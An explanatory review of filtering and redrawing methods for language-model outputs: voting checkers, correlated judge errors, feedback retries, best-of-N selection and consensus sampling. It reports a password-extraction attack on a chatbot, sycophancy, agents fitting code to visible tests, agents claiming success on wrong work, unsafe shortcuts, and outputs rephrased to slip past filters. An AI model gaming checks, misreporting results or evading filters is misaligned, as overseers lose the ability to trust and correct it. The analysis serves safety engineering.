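An algorithm can always check whether a text contains a phrase from a banned list, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it would ever perform some harmful action. A program could run another computation first and do harm only if that computation finished, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can always tell whether a computation will finish. Amer and colleagues point out that a monitor can enforce a ban on harmful actions while a program runs, if it sees every action beforehand and can stop it. The ban can also be enforced in advance for programs that are certain to finish within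 a known number of steps.

The theorem implies little about how often a real filter fails. Real models have a maximum output length, so they can produce only finitely many texts, and a perfect guard exists in principle even if nobody knows how to build it. The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error. For any policy and any model, some finite list of texts covers at least 99.9% of what the model produces. A guard that passes only the permitted texts on that list never passes a forbidden text, and it wrongly blocks at most 0.1% of outputs. This guard exists even though no general method can sort every such list correctly. It enforces only the policy as written, which may be far from what its writers meant.

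A regenerate-until-pass loop needs a guard that never misses a violation, but it can tolerate false alarms by drawing again, as long as the model sometimes produces something that passes. This makes it possible to enforce even some undecidable policies. No algorithm can determine the truth of every arithmetic statement, but a proof checker can determine whether a text is a valid proof of one. A loop that releases only statements whose proofs pass the checker will therefore never release a false one, though it will withhold every true statement that the model cannot prove.

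## A chatbot checked by voting language models

Ordinary chatbot answers have no filter as reliable as a proof checker. Jake Watts and Joel Sokol of the Georgia Institute of Technology proposed combining unreliable filters into a more reliable one by having language models vote. They posted *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* in 2024 and published an expanded version in September 2026. In their method, Repeated Checking with Regeneration, n checkers examine each output separately. The system releases the output if at least k approve and otherwise generates a new one, with no limit on the number of attempts.

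All n checkers are the same model with the same instructions. Their verdicts differ only because the model generates its text at random, so each vote is a recheck of the same output. Watts and Sokol claim that the failure rate, or the harmful share of released outputs, falls exponentially as the operator spends more on checking. Whether it does depends on how much the checkers' mistakes overlap.

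### Predicting the failure rate from a sample

To choose n and k, the operator generates a sample of responses to a request, labels each one as good or bad, and has the checkers examine each one many times. Watts and Sokol then give two ways to predict the failure rate.

The simpler estimator uses only the average approval rates of good and bad responses. If each checker approves a response with probability a, the chance that at least k of n approve is

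P(a) = Σ C(n, i) aⁱ(1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n

This formula gives the miss rate m from the average approval rate of bad responses, and the harmless pass rate g from the average approval rate of good ones. The predicted failure rate is then hm/s, as for any other filter.

The more careful estimator uses a separate approval rate for each response in the sample. It calculates P for each response, then divides the sum for the bad responses by the sum for all responses.

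Averaging the approval rate across bad responses makes the filter look safer than it is, because a response's chance of release rises much faster than its approval rate. With three approvals needed out of six, doubling the approval rate from 10% to 20% raises the chance of release from 1.6% to 9.9%. Bad responses with above-average approval rates therefore raise the number released by more than those with below-average rates lower it.

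The next table uses invented numbers. In both cases, checkers approve bad responses 18% of the time on average. In the uneven case, a fifth of the bad responses have an approval rate of 70% and the rest have a rate of 5%. Good responses have an approval rate of 95%.

| Approvals needed | Miss rate, all bad responses alike | Miss rate, uneven | Good responses passed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 of 6 | 7.6% | 19% | Over 99.9% |
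| 15 of 30 | 0.007% | 20% | Over 99.9% |
| 27 of 30 | Practically 0% | 0.2% | 94% |

If all bad responses are alike, going from 6 checkers to 30 nearly eliminates misses. In the uneven case, the extra checkers don't help until the threshold rises above 70%, because they only make it more certain that the bad responses that checkers tend to approve will get a majority.

### What the two experiments found

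Each experiment tested a single request. In one, GPT-4o-mini solved a short algebra problem whose answer is 7. A scripted user then said they were fairly sure the answer was 5. This tested for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth. The model's final answer was wrong 62 times out of 100. The checkers, also GPT-4o-mini, saw only the problem and the final answer.

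In the other experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo played a customer service agent with a secret password, and an attack prompt got it to reveal something about the password 11 times out of 50. The checkers read the attack and the reply, reasoned about them, and gave a verdict. Another model call then reduced each verdict to yes or no.

Watts and Sokol used six checkers and ran each loop until it had released 1,000 responses. All the draws in an experiment answer the same request, so we can treat each draw as the first one for a separate request. This shows what would have happened if the system had refused whenever the first check failed.

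| | Sycophancy task | Password task |
|---|---:|---:|
| Draws | 2,405 | 1,137 |
| Harmful releases out of 1,000 | 156 | 32 |
| Harmful share with no checkers, from the initial sample | 62% | 22% |
| Escapes per request, redrawing until a pass | 15.6% | 3.2% |
| Escapes per request, first draw only | 6.5% | 2.8% |
| Requests without an answer, first draw only | 58% | 12% |

The voting filter removed most of the harm in both tasks. On the sycophancy task, redrawing multiplied the escape rate per request by 2.4, but it also raised the share of requests answered correctly from 35% to 84%. On the password task, most first draws passed, so redrawing changed little.

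Each released answer cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one in the sycophancy loop, and about 11 times as much in the password loop, because each password check cost more than generating the reply. Watts and Sokol point out that an operator could run the checkers one at a time and stop once the outcome is settled. If three approvals out of six are enough, a response that checkers approve 95% of the time would need just over three checks on average instead of six.

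Both estimators came close on the sycophancy task, where the simple one predicted a failure rate of 15.5% and the careful one 17.2%. This is probably because the checkers saw only the final number. All correct responses looked the same to them, and so did any wrong responses that ended in 5, so approval rates could not vary much.

On the password task, the simple estimator predicted a failure rate of 2.2% and the careful one 4.2%. The actual rate was 3.2%. The simple estimator came this close because it used too high a share of harmful draws and too low a miss rate, and these errors partly offset each other. The checkers rejected 136 harmful responses and one harmless one, and passed 32 harmful ones. So 168 of the 1,137 draws were harmful, or 14.8%, rather than the 22% estimated from 50 responses, though a sample that small could differ by chance. The checkers' miss rate was 19%, while the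 simple estimator implies 8%. If 22% of the draws had been harmful, the same miss rate would have made the failure rate about 5%, more than twice the simple estimator's prediction. The careful estimator implies a miss rate of between 15% and 16%, which is much closer to the actual 19%.

### Three approvals or four

The 2026 paper gives the threshold in both experiments as four approvals out of six, but its formula yields the published predictions only with a threshold of three. The next table applies the simple estimator to the paper's approval rates.

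| Approvals needed out of six | Sycophancy: failure rate | Sycophancy: draws per release | Password: failure rate | Password: draws per release |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 15.5% | 2.3 | 2.2% | 1.25 |
| 4 | 3.7% | 3.2 | 0.35% | 1.28 |
| 5 | 0.6% | 5.4 | 0.03% | 1.32 |
| Actual result | 15.6% | 2.4 | 3.2% | 1.14 |

The sycophancy loop also needed about as many draws as expected with a threshold of three approvals, so the system itself probably released responses with three approvals. The mismatch probably comes from a change in the definition of k. In Watts and Sokol's 2024 version, k was the number of disapprovals that triggered a redraw, so k = 4 released a response when the checkers split three to three. The 2026 version defines k as the number of approvals needed but still gives it as 4.

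The estimator predicts that requiring one more approval on the sycophancy task would cut the failure rate to a quarter of its current value and increase the number of draws by about a third. Its predictions are less trustworthy for stricter thresholds, because a few popular bad responses distort them more.

### When failures fall exponentially with cost

Watts and Sokol calculated which n and k reach each target failure rate with the least compute. With the simple estimator, every tenfold reduction in failures takes about as much compute as 3.8 extra unchecked answers on the sycophancy task and 3.5 on the password task. With the careful estimator, it takes as much as 9.9 and 13.4. They extrapolate that a failure rate of one in a trillion would take 50 and 41 times the compute of an unchecked answer with the simple estimator, and about 109 and 160 times with the careful one. The lowest failure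 rate they measured was 3.2%, so these figures are predictions from their mathematical model, not observations.

Their proof relies on the way votes settle down as n grows. With many checkers, the share that approve a response comes close to its approval rate a. If the threshold is a fixed fraction β = k/n above a, the chance that the response passes shrinks roughly as e^(−nD), where

D = β ln(β/a) + (1 − β) ln((1 − β)/(1 − a))

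For a bad response with a 70% approval rate and a threshold of 90%, D is about 0.116, so every 20 extra checkers make its release about ten times less likely. A good response with an approval rate above 90% passes almost every time once n is large. The compute needed for checking grows in proportion to n, while the probability of failure falls exponentially.

This works only if some safe response gets more approval than every unsafe one, so that a threshold can separate them. The safe responses above the threshold must also be reasonably common. If the model produced one only once in a thousand draws, the loop would need about a thousand draws per release. The compute required would still grow in proportion to n, but with a very large constant factor.

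Suppose instead that the most approved response is unsafe. For any n and k, a response with a higher approval rate is at least as likely to pass as one with a lower rate, so the unsafe response is at least as likely to pass as any other. Its share of releases therefore can't be smaller than its share of draws, and no choice of n and k can bring the failure rate below that share.

For example, suppose 78% of draws are safe, and each checker approves them 95% of the time. Another 21.9% are unsafe and are approved 18% of the time. The remaining 0.1% are a single unsafe response that checkers approve 99% of the time. Requiring 15 approvals out of 30 stops nearly all of the ordinary unsafe responses and leaves a failure rate of 0.13%, the lowest this filter can reach. Stricter votes raise the failure rate because they reject safe responses more often than that single unsafe response. The failure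 rate is 0.44% when 30 checkers must approve unanimously, 7% with 100 checkers, and 83% with 200.

Watts and Sokol report that the condition held in both tests, but acknowledge that nobody can guarantee it when there are so many possible responses. A sample of 50 is far too small to establish it, because a response that makes up one in a thousand draws would be missing from 95% of such samples. An attacker has a reason to look for an exception, a prompt whose harmful responses seem acceptable to the checkers.

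### The exact condition for extra votes to help

Operators who add a few votes, rather than thousands, need to know whether those votes help at all. Iyengar derives the condition as part of SPLIT, the method for dividing a computing budget between drawing and checking. The harmful share of released outputs, hm/(hm + (1 − h)g), depends on the filter only through the ratio of m to g. Let m₁ and g₁ be the rates with one vote, and mₙ and gₙ those with a majority of n votes. For a given request, the extra votes lower the harmful share if and only if

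mₙ/m₁ < gₙ/g₁

A majority vote amplifies whatever most of the individual votes favor. In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong answers pass each check with probability 75%, and the other 40% pass with probability 5%. A single check misses 47% of wrong answers. A majority vote over a very large number of checks misses 60%, because every answer in the first group passes more than half of its checks.

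The effect of voting on quality depends on how it changes g, the rate at which correct answers pass. If 90% of correct answers always pass and the rest never do, voting leaves g at 90%. For a model that is right 40% of the time, voting then lowers the correct share of passing answers from 56% to 50%. But if every correct answer passes each check with probability 60%, voting raises g from 60% to 100%, and the same model's correct share rises from 46% to 53% even though the filter misses more wrong answers.

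Iyengar tested the condition on published verdicts from eight language models that judged answers by Llama 3.1 70B. Each vote came from a randomly picked judge. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers got past at least six of the eight judges. Going from one vote to the majority of nine raised the miss rate from 50.7% to 53.4% (a factor of 1.05) and the share of correct answers that passed from 93.1% to 95.5% (a factor of 1.03). The share of problems for which the system released a correct answer changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points.

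Voting did help on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where nine votes cut the miss rate by a quarter and raised the pass rate of correct answers by 7%. This raised the share of questions for which the system released a correct answer by 1.2 percentage points when it drew 4 answers per question, and by 4.8 points when it drew 64. The same judges and voting rule gave no gain on the other subject, so an operator has to measure the effect on their own traffic.

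Relying on averages produces errors here, much as it does in Watts and Sokol's simple estimator. When Iyengar used the judges' average error rates across all GPQA questions, the formula predicted a gain of 10 points with 64 answers, twice the actual gain. The average doesn't reflect how the judges' error rates vary with the difficulty of the question. Using each question's own rates from a labeled sample brought the prediction down to 4.6 points.

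Votes also use money that could pay for more draws. If a vote costs as much as a new answer, always taking nine votes did 1.7 points worse on MATH-500 and 3.8 points worse on GPQA than the best split of the budget between votes and draws. Taking a single vote did only 0.1 points worse than the best split on MATH-500 but 2.6 points worse on GPQA, where a moderate number of votes was best.

### Asking the same model again

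Several studies have examined repeated votes by one model, as in Repeated Checking with Regeneration. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked each judge several times to choose the better of two responses. They measured the correlation between a judge's errors on the same item, where 0 means the votes are independent and 1 means the judge always repeats its verdict. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

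Predictions that treated the votes as independent were typically off by 8 to 9 percentage points. Yang and colleagues got within 1 point by giving each item its own probability of a correct vote, drawn from a distribution whose spread matched the measured correlation. Watts and Sokol's careful estimator makes the same correction, but uses a list of sampled responses instead of a smooth curve.

The correction assumes that votes are independent once the item is fixed, and some evidence for this comes from a different task. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates. After subtracting the model's average error on each question, the remaining errors of repeated draws had a correlation of almost zero. Averaging repeated draws can cancel out these remaining errors, but it can't remove the model's average error on the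 question.

A judge's votes vary a lot on some items and hardly at all on others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini, the checker in the sycophancy experiment, compared 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. It gave the same verdict every time on 8 pairs, while more than a fifth of its votes went against the majority on each of another 8. On average, it took 11 votes to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50. The majority verdict may still be wrong, and repeat votes add no information on items where the verdict is always the same.

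Repeated votes can still help when a model's answers vary but are usually right. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that the majority vote of three runs agreed with human judgments more often than a single run did on average. For two of the models, it also agreed more often than the best of the three runs.

Proofs that assume independent votes give much stronger guarantees. Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, analyze a similar scheme and prove that the chance of accepting a wrong answer shrinks exponentially with the number of judges. Their experiments match the theory exactly, but they simulated each judge's vote by flipping the answer's true label with probability 25%, independently each time. The experiments therefore confirm the arithmetic but don't test whether real judges err independently.

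### Asking different models

Watts and Sokol note that the checkers needn't come from the same model family as the generator. Mixing models should help if their blind spots differ, but research suggests that many are shared. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined more than 350 models and found that their errors were correlated, more strongly among accurate models and among those from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of benchmarks, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

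A standard formula from survey statistics converts such correlations into an effective number of independent votes. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.4 even an unlimited panel is worth only 2.5 votes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time,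 but independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the errors may be defensible readings, but that doesn't explain why the models made the same ones.

More accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten judges built from five small open models had errors with an average correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those of several models from one company. Adding five small models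 to a panel of six leading ones doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups shared few errors. But the three leading models on their own were right slightly more often than the mixed panel.

The effective number can also be a poor guide to safety. Hossain and colleagues changed the labels on some items so that judges with a known bias toward one position would be wrong together. The measured correlation between votes fell and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the majority had become less reliable. A single average can't distinguish errors spread across the panel from errors concentrated in a group large enough to decide a vote.

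When models share many of their errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the votes didn't show which one.

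Results are better on other tasks. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), several models helped select among 12 candidate solutions to reasoning problems. On every benchmark with room for improvement, their consensus selected correct solutions more often than a single checking model or any other practical method tested. The paper attributes the gain to the models making different errors, and its formula includes a limit set by the errors they share. The advice to use different models is therefore sound only to the extent that an operator has checked that they fail on different outputs.

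### How strict the vote should be

A majority vote may be a poor rule when judges tend to approve too much. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models check feedback that language models had written for students on 366 faulty programs. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than a quarter of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When an item was rejected if at least four judges called it invalid, the panel caught 30.9% and passed 95.5% of the valid items. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

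A loop that redraws can use an even stricter vote. On the password task, raising the threshold from three approvals to five would increase the number of draws by about 5%, by the simple estimator. The increase would be much larger on requests where the model rarely produces anything harmless.

A stricter voting rule can't make up for checkers that seldom recognize a fault. About 7.5% of Jain and colleagues' hand-labeled feedback was invalid. If a loop used their four-vote veto and regenerated the feedback after every rejection, about 5.5% of the feedback it released would still be invalid, despite running 14 checks on each attempt.

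## Retries that use the filter's feedback or scores

A loop that regenerates from scratch ignores the filter's reasons for rejecting an output. Many software libraries put those reasons into the next prompt so the model can correct the fault. Other systems use the filter's scores, generating several outputs and releasing the one that scores highest. Both methods use more information from the filter than a plain loop, but they also give the filter's mistakes more influence over what the system releases.

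### What three libraries do after a failed check

Guardrails AI's toolkit, Pydantic AI (a library for building agents) and Instructor (a library for getting structured data from language models) can send the error message back to the model.

| Library | Does the error message go back? | Default retries | When retries run out |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Guardrails AI | With the "reask" setting | 1 | Returns a result marked as failed |
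| Pydantic AI | Yes | 1 | Stops with an error |
| Instructor | Yes | 0 | Stops with an error that lists the failed attempts |

According to Guardrails AI's *Guards*, a result marked as failed may still contain the invalid output, so a developer who doesn't check the mark could release something the filter rejected. The other two libraries make this mistake harder because, by default, the program gets an error instead of an answer. Instructor's *Retry Mechanisms* lists zero as the default number of retries, so a developer has to turn them on.

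Pydantic's *Retries* explains that each tool an agent uses has its own retry count, which returns to zero whenever the tool succeeds. A tool that alternates between failure and success can therefore fail many times in one run, even with the default limit of one retry. The library also keeps failed attempts in the conversation, along with the instruction "Fix the errors and try again", and the model sees them again if a later run reuses that conversation. A developer who wants independent redraws has to restart the request without that history.

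### Format checks and safety checks

Feedback does little harm when the check tests exactly what is required. If a program needs a price above zero, any output with a positive price meets the requirement, however the model arrived at it. But the price can still be wrong. In one of Instructor's examples, the input gives a pen's price as −5, so the model can pass the check only by dropping the minus sign or making up a number.

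*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes a similar gap in an agent that operated business software. The software rejected malformed requests with clear errors but did not flag violations of company policy. The agent almost always reported success, even when its solution was wrong.

A safety check looks for signs of harm, and an output can still be harmful after those signs are removed. The libraries nevertheless use the same retry loop for safety checks as for format checks. Guardrails AI shows a check for personal data with the "reask" setting, and Instructor retries both when data is badly formed and when a language model judges a statement objectionable. In the bad-language example in Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions*, the message to the model lists every banned word, including one that the output didn't contain. The model might respond politely or rephrase the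 same insult, and the filter would pass either response.

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) uses a guardrail whose feedback depends on the problem. If an agent's plan needs a correction, the feedback is to reconsider the next step and continue. If the whole task is harmful, the feedback is to use no tools and explain why the agent can't comply.

### When feedback raises the miss rate

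The formula for a capped loop assumes that the harmful share h and the miss rate m stay the same from one draw to the next. Feedback can change both, because the model writes the next output in response to what the filter flagged. h falls if the model repairs the fault, but m rises if the model removes only what the filter can detect.

The next table uses the earlier example of 1,000 requests, with h = 40%, m = 5% and g = 80%, and up to three draws per request. If feedback repairs faults, h falls to 20% on the second draw and 10% on the third. If feedback hides faults, m rises to 20% on the second draw and 50% on the third. All these rates are invented.

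| Effect of feedback | Harmless answers | Escapes | Harmful share of releases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (independent draws) | 840 | 35 | 4.0% |
| Repairs faults | 926 | 26 | 2.7% |
| Hides faults | 826 | 104 | 11% |
| Repairs some and hides others | 915 | 48 | 5.0% |

If feedback only hides faults, three times as many harmful outputs escape as with independent draws. In the last row, the harmful share (h) halves at each retry, but more harmful outputs still escape than with independent draws because the miss rate (m) more than doubles each time. The chance that a draw is harmful and passes the filter is hm, so feedback makes a retry safer only if h falls by a larger factor than m rises.

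You can't tell from the pass rate whether feedback is repairing faults, hiding them or doing both. Feedback raises the pass rate for second outputs in all three cases, from 50% with independent draws to 65% if it repairs faults, 56% if it hides them and 68% if it does both.

Feedback also undermines both bounds for capped loops. If it makes faults harder for the filter to catch, the chance that a draw ends in an escape rises from 2% on the first attempt to 8% on the second and 20% on the third. In total, 10.4% of requests then end in an escape, which exceeds the bound of 6% (three times the first attempt's 2%). The bound 1 − (1 − m)^K still holds if m is the highest miss rate at any attempt, but that rate is now 50% instead of 5%, which raises the bound from 14% to 88%.

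### Experiments with feedback

Feedback can fix many failed outputs when the check is close to the real goal. The system in *ATLAS* (2026) translates finished programs back into the intermediate code that compilers work with. Five rounds of feedback raised the share of translations that compiled from 87.8% to 99.2%, and the share that ran correctly from 56.9% to 94.5%. Two more rounds raised the share that ran correctly by only half a percentage point.

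Poor feedback can be worse than none. In *ExecCritic* (2026), one agent writes tests for problems from SWE-bench Verified, and another revises its patches in response to the results. When both agents had special training, feedback raised the share of problems solved from 68.3% to 72.6%. The paper's figures imply that the same repair agent solved only 64.6% with tests from an untrained model, less than it solved without feedback. An untrained repair agent's share likewise fell from 61.2% to 57.3% with the untrained model's tests. A likely reason is that the agents changed correct patches to satisfy faulty tests.

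In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) counted how many passing patches were wrong before and after feedback. For each of 449 problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a patch and a test, and the researchers later ran the developers' own tests to see which patches worked. At the first attempt, 229 patches passed Claude's test, and 50 of them (22%) were wrong. Claude then revised the other 220 for up to 15 rounds while able to see the test. Another 22 passed, and 14 of them (64%) were wrong. With GPT-4o, the share of passing patches that were wrong rose from 33% to 59%.

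Feedback may not have caused the rise, because the remaining problems were probably harder and the experiment had no fresh redraws for comparison. Ahmed and colleagues also tried hiding the test, so that the model learned only whether its patch had passed. Across both models, 19 of the 30 revised patches that passed with the test hidden were wrong (63%), compared with 27 of 44 (61%) when the model could see the test. Hiding the test reduced the number of passes without making them more reliable, which suggests that difficulty explains much of the rise. Rykhtik's small comparison included fresh redraws, and repairs did much worse than redraws for one model and slightly better for the other.

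In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents built or improved other agents and could test their work on a few visible cases before the researchers graded it on hidden ones. Difficulty can't explain the results. In one task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched keywords to ready-made instructions for the types of case it could see. Its score rose by 59.4 points on the visible cases and fell by 15.1 on the hidden ones. Another of its submissions scored 100 on the visible cases and 28.3 on the hidden ones. Of 25 attempts to improve an existing agent, 14 produced code fitted to the visible cases.

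*OSGuard* (2026) tested a guardrail that explains its objections. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 45 computer tasks, each with a tempting but unsafe shortcut. For example, one task was to clear the YouTube entries from a browsing history, and the shortcut was to delete the whole history. Gemini 3 Pro Preview checked each action before the agent took it. If it objected, the agent received the reason and could propose up to two alternatives. If it rejected both, the system stopped the task.

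The guardrail reduced the number of tasks completed unsafely only from 17 to 15, and the number completed safely stayed at 28. It led the agent to a safe solution in one case, and stopped one unsafe run and one safe one. The main problem was probably that the guardrail missed unsafe actions, since it correctly classified only half of the sampled actions from such tasks. Too few outcomes changed to show whether feedback also made these misses more frequent.

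Approval is also a form of feedback if the loop continues after a pass. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six models answer questions about medical images and check their own answers for five turns. Each verdict and its explanation went into the prompt for the next attempt. When the first answer was wrong, the model approved a wrong answer at least once in 88% of cases. In a test on two of the five datasets, five of the six models ended less accurate than they started, and one lost 17 points.

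Jin and colleagues then replaced the general question "is this answer correct?" with a more specific check. The model worked out what in the image would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival, then looked for it without seeing either answer. This lowered the 88% to 43% and raised average final accuracy from 38.6% to 41.3%. The check took about nine model calls per answer.

A filter can be good at judging outputs and bad at explaining how to improve them, or the reverse. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the two abilities separately, inside the loop. The system in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) has a checker report on each attempt so that the model can revise its proof, but accepts only a proof that passes five checks. An operator needs a separate check to detect flaws that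 the checker never recognizes, and the results of that check must never go back to the model, as with the hidden tests in *AgentSWE*.

### Releasing the highest-scoring output

In best-of-N sampling, a system draws N outputs and releases the one with the highest score. The system always releases an output unless the operator also sets a minimum score. Whether this works better than releasing the first output that passes depends on how reliable the filter's highest scores are.

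To see why, suppose that the possible scores are 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let R(b) be the chance that an output scores b or lower, and q(b) the share of outputs with score b that are correct. All N outputs score b or lower with probability R(b)^N, so the highest score is exactly b with probability R(b)^N − R(b − 1)^N. If the system breaks ties at random,

chance of releasing a correct output = Σ q(b)[R(b)^N − R(b − 1)^N], summed over all scores b

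As N grows, R(b)^N shrinks to zero for every score b below the top one. The released output then almost always has the top score, so its chance of being correct approaches q at that score. Iyengar proves this and an equivalent result for continuous scores.

In an invented example, 50% of outputs get a low score, and 20% of those are correct. Another 49% get a high score, and 90% of those are correct. The last 1% get the top score, but only 30% of those are correct, perhaps because they have an unusual feature that the filter scores too highly.

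| Outputs drawn | Chance that the highest-scoring one is correct |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 54% |
| 6 | 85% |
| 30 | 74% |
| 100 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 30% |

A loop that releases the first output with a high or top score does better here than best-of-N. Whatever the cap, 89% of the outputs it releases are correct. Only one passing output in fifty has the top score, so the accuracy of top-scoring outputs has little effect on that figure. If 99% of top-scoring outputs were correct, best-of-N would approach 99%, while the loop would reach only 90%.

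Iyengar found that Weaver, a scorer that combines the verdicts of many imperfect judges and scoring models, performed very differently from one subject to another. The system generated between 4 and 64 answers and released the one with the highest score. On MATH-500, 86% to 93% of the released answers were correct, compared with about 81% when language-model judges made the selection. On GPQA, only about 43% were correct, compared with 46% to 49% when the system used a single judge's verdict per answer. An operator can't assume that a scorer that works well on one subject will work well on another.

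A redrawing loop can also become more selective by raising the score needed to pass. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that for a single request it then approaches the same accuracy as best-of-N. As the threshold rises, the filter passes fewer harmful and fewer harmless outputs, and the result depends on the ratio g/m. If that ratio approaches L at the top of the scale, then

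limiting share of correct releases = (1 − h)L / ((1 − h)L + h)

If a model is right half the time and correct answers are nine times as likely as wrong ones to score near the top, the limit on accuracy is 90%. If correct and wrong answers are equally likely to score near the top, the limit is 50%, the same as without the filter. A model trained to pass the filter can approach the same limit as the redrawing loop. Dorner and colleagues prove that the trained model's outputs come to match the loop's as the penalty for departing from its original behavior shrinks.

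The redrawing loop usually reaches the same accuracy as best-of-N with less computation. For the same average number of draws, it is at least as accurate, provided that a higher score never means a lower chance of being correct. Experiments with Qwen3 and Llama models on two sets of math problems were consistent with this. On one of the sets, GSM8K, a small and a large checking model gave the same accuracy when the system drew few answers, but different accuracy when it drew more. Results from a few draws depend mainly on how the filter treats low-scoring outputs, so they are weak evidence of how it performs on high-scoring ones.

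A strict threshold also helps only with enough attempts. When Iyengar applied a threshold of 0.5 to a coding agent's single attempt at each SWE-bench problem, the share solved fell from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. His planning method used no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

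### When more draws make the result worse

The rise and fall in the best-of-N example is a case of overoptimization, in which selecting harder for a score eventually makes the real result worse. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton gave an influential early account of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows the same pattern with several reward models (models trained to score answers), as accuracy on GSM8K first rises with N and then falls.

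*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the pattern as inevitable for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-N. More draws never hurt if the scorer is perfect, though, so the pattern can't be inevitable for every scorer. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that, when outputs are either right or wrong, accuracy can fall as N grows only if a higher score means a lower chance of being right somewhere on the scale, as it does for the top 1% in the invented example.

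Both papers on overoptimization propose trusting extreme scores less. The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* lowers the score of any response unlike those the reward model was trained on, in proportion to the estimated uncertainty. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* instead proposes adjusting how strongly the system selects for the score, aiming to stop optimizing before actual quality declines.

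An operator can also check for the problem directly by having people label the highest-scoring outputs. A random sample would contain too few of them. In the invented example, a random sample of 100 outputs would include about one with the top score, but outputs with that score would make up 63% of releases at N = 100.

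## Two samplers with proved limits: consensus sampling and value-filtered decoding

Every loop described so far relies on a filter that scores or judges outputs, and the operator has to measure how often the filter misses harm. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) proposed a loop that compares the probabilities several models assign to an output, without checking the output for harm. It tends to reject outputs that only a few of the models would be likely to write. They proved a limit on how often harmful outputs get through. Value-filtered decoding, a method from 2026, also has a proved limit, but on how often it interferes with safe answers.

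### How consensus sampling works

The operator has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. (Here s is a number of models, not the pass rate.) The sampler must be able to calculate how likely each model is to generate a given output. Language models allow this, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The procedure has four steps:

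1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models assigns to that output.
3. Release the output with probability A/M, where A is the average of the s lowest probabilities and M is the average of all k.
4. If the output isn't released, start again. Abstain after R rounds.

Suppose two of three models are safe. If the three models assign probabilities of 20%, 30% and 40% to an output, then A is 25%, M is 30%, and the sampler releases the output 83% of the time. If one model assigns a probability of 90% to an output and the other two assign it one in a billion, the sampler releases it about once in 300 million times.

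### Why the risk has a limit

In each round, the sampler draws a particular output with probability M and then releases it with probability A/M, so the chance of both is A. Adding A over all possible outputs gives Z, the chance that a round releases something. The sampler abstains only if all R rounds fail, which happens with probability (1 − Z)^R.

For any set of harmful outputs, the chance that one round releases one of them is the sum of A over that set. For each output, the average of the s lowest probabilities can't exceed the average over any s models, including the s safest overall. The chance of harm in one round is therefore at most the average risk of the safest s models. Over R rounds it is at most R times that average, for the same reason that a capped loop's risk is at most K times its one-draw escape rate.

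The proof holds however bad an attacker makes the other models. If the attacker raises the probability of a harmful output in those models, the sampler draws it more often, but M also rises, so the sampler accepts it less often. The proof also covers every set of outputs at once, so nobody has to define harm in advance.

With R = 20 and Z = 0.2, the sampler abstains 1.2% of the time (0.8^20), and its risk is at most 20 times the average risk of the safest s models. If that average is one in a million, the limit is 20 in a million, but if it is 10%, the limit is 200%, which is useless.

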